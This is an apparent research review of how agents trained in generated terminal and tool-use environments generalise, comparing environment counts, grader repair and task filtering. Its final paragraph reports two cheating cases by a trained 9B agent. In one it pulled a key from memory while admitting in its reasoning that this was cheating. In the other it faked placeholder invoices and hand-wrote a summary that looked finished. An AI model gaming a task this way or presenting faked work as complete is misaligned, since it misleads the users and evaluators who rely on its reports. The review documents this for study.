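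*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training carries over because reinforcement learning mostly changes an agent's behaviours, which are useful in any domain. Behaviours include inspecting the files first or abandoning an approach that keeps failing, as distinct from skills such as writing a correct search command. When the researchers predicted from a record whether an attempt had succeeded, measures of behaviour ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the presence of particular skills and 50% for guessing. This is a correlation, and an attempt that is going well may leave more room for careful behaviour. But the explanation does fit the gains from bug repairs and the jump in mathematics.

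### More environments or better ones

Two groups varied the number of tool-use environments. Wang and colleagues trained their 4B model on 10, 100 and 526 environments. Its scores fell severely with 10, probably because it adapted to those few environments, but rose substantially with 100 and rose again with 526. Xu and colleagues compared 50, 75 and 85 environments and also found that more was better. They read the smaller gain from 75 to 85 as a sign of diminishing returns, but that step added only 10 environments, while the step from 50 to 75 added 25.

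Comparisons between collections of environments are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues' 4B model, trained on 85 environments, beat the models trained on 191 and 526 environments on BFCL's multi-turn questions, but at 8B the model trained on 191 was ahead. The groups also trained their models differently, so the number of environments alone can't explain the results.

For terminal tasks, Ivison and colleagues kept the model and training recipe fixed and changed only the training set. Models trained on the five sets with more than 6,000 tasks averaged 27.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and those trained on the eight smaller sets averaged 23.5. Within those groups, size predicted the score only weakly. Training on 2,492 tasks from *Endless Terminals* gave a score of 28.4, and training on SWE-smith's 59,136 tasks gave 27.3.

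Their training recipe limits how much a large task set can help. Each run takes 500 steps with eight groups of attempts per step, so it learns from about 4,000 groups. The trainer draws more tasks than that because it skips groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, but a run of this length would still leave most of SWE-smith unused. Tens of thousands of tasks are useful only to developers with enough compute to train on them. *EnvSched* (2026) studies how to choose which tasks to train on from an existing pool.

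Repairing the graders helped more clearly than adding tasks. An LLM judged the graders in 76.4% of Ivison and colleagues' first-draft tasks too weak to enforce the instruction. Training on the drafts gave scores of 59.8 on Terminal-Bench Lite and 27.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 65.6 and 29.6 after training on the repaired set. The gain on Lite is probably real, but the gain on 2.1 is within the noise.

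The unrepaired set had still produced about three quarters of the total gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Weak graders evidently did not stop the model from learning, perhaps because it was usually trying to do the task and a loose grader still rejects most failures. Ivison and colleagues also had the 9B model write its own training tasks, which were judged and repaired in the same way. Training on those 3,100 tasks brought its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 27.3, the same as training on the 14,601 unrepaired tasks written by Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model.

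Yao and colleagues instead filtered an earlier version of the same set. A judge checked each task for eight kinds of fault, such as a weak grader or an instruction that doesn't match the tests, and found at least one in more than 60% of them. GPT-5.4 then attempted each remaining task twice, and the researchers dropped those it failed both times. This left about 3,500 tasks, fewer than 30% of the original. The researchers report that, for models from 2B to 27B parameters, average gains from training on the filtered set were 106% larger on Terminal-Bench Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than from training on the full set.

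These percentages are relative to the original gain, so they can look large when that gain was small. If a model had gained 0.3 points from the full set, a gain of one point would count as 233% more.

Yao and colleagues also penalised turns in which the agent repeats itself without learning anything new, so filtering was not the only change. In *Endless Terminals*, such loops accounted for 39% of the tasks that the best model never solved, so the penalty could have helped without any filtering. The filter also removed tasks that were too hard, not just faulty ones. Still, the two groups got similar results with different methods, and a builder with a few thousand tasks should probably spend any additional money on checking graders. Someone with 10 or 50 tool-use worlds should build more first.

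### Large developers and real use

The benchmark scores of large developers' models are weak evidence that training in generated environments carries over to human-built tests, because DeepSeek, Reflection and Xiaomi all train on a mix of generated tasks and other tasks. DeepSeek also trained a separate copy of its model only on generated general-agent tasks. That copy's results can show that a model learns something from those tasks, but not how much they added to the finished model.

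Isolating the contribution of the generated tasks would take a second full training run with other tasks in their place. For Xiaomi's larger model, that would cost roughly another $2.6 million.

There is even less evidence on real use, since none of the studies in the table tested its models with people doing their own work. The closest they came was testing on live tool servers. On MCP-Universe, whose tasks include finding places and analysing financial data, Wang and colleagues' 4B model solved 12 of 179 tasks after training, up from 11, and their 8B model solved 20, up from 12. Xu and colleagues' 8B model more than doubled its pass rate on MCP-Atlas but still failed 86% of the tasks.

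Ivison and colleagues also read some of their trained 9B model's attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the agent had to recover an encryption key by attacking a cipher, but it imported the key from the program's memory instead. It called this cheating in its reasoning and submitted the answer anyway. In the other, the agent accidentally deleted the invoices it was supposed to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the summary by hand. Both attempts scored 0, so the benchmark counts them as ordinary failures, but a person who had asked for the invoice summary would have received a file that looked finished.
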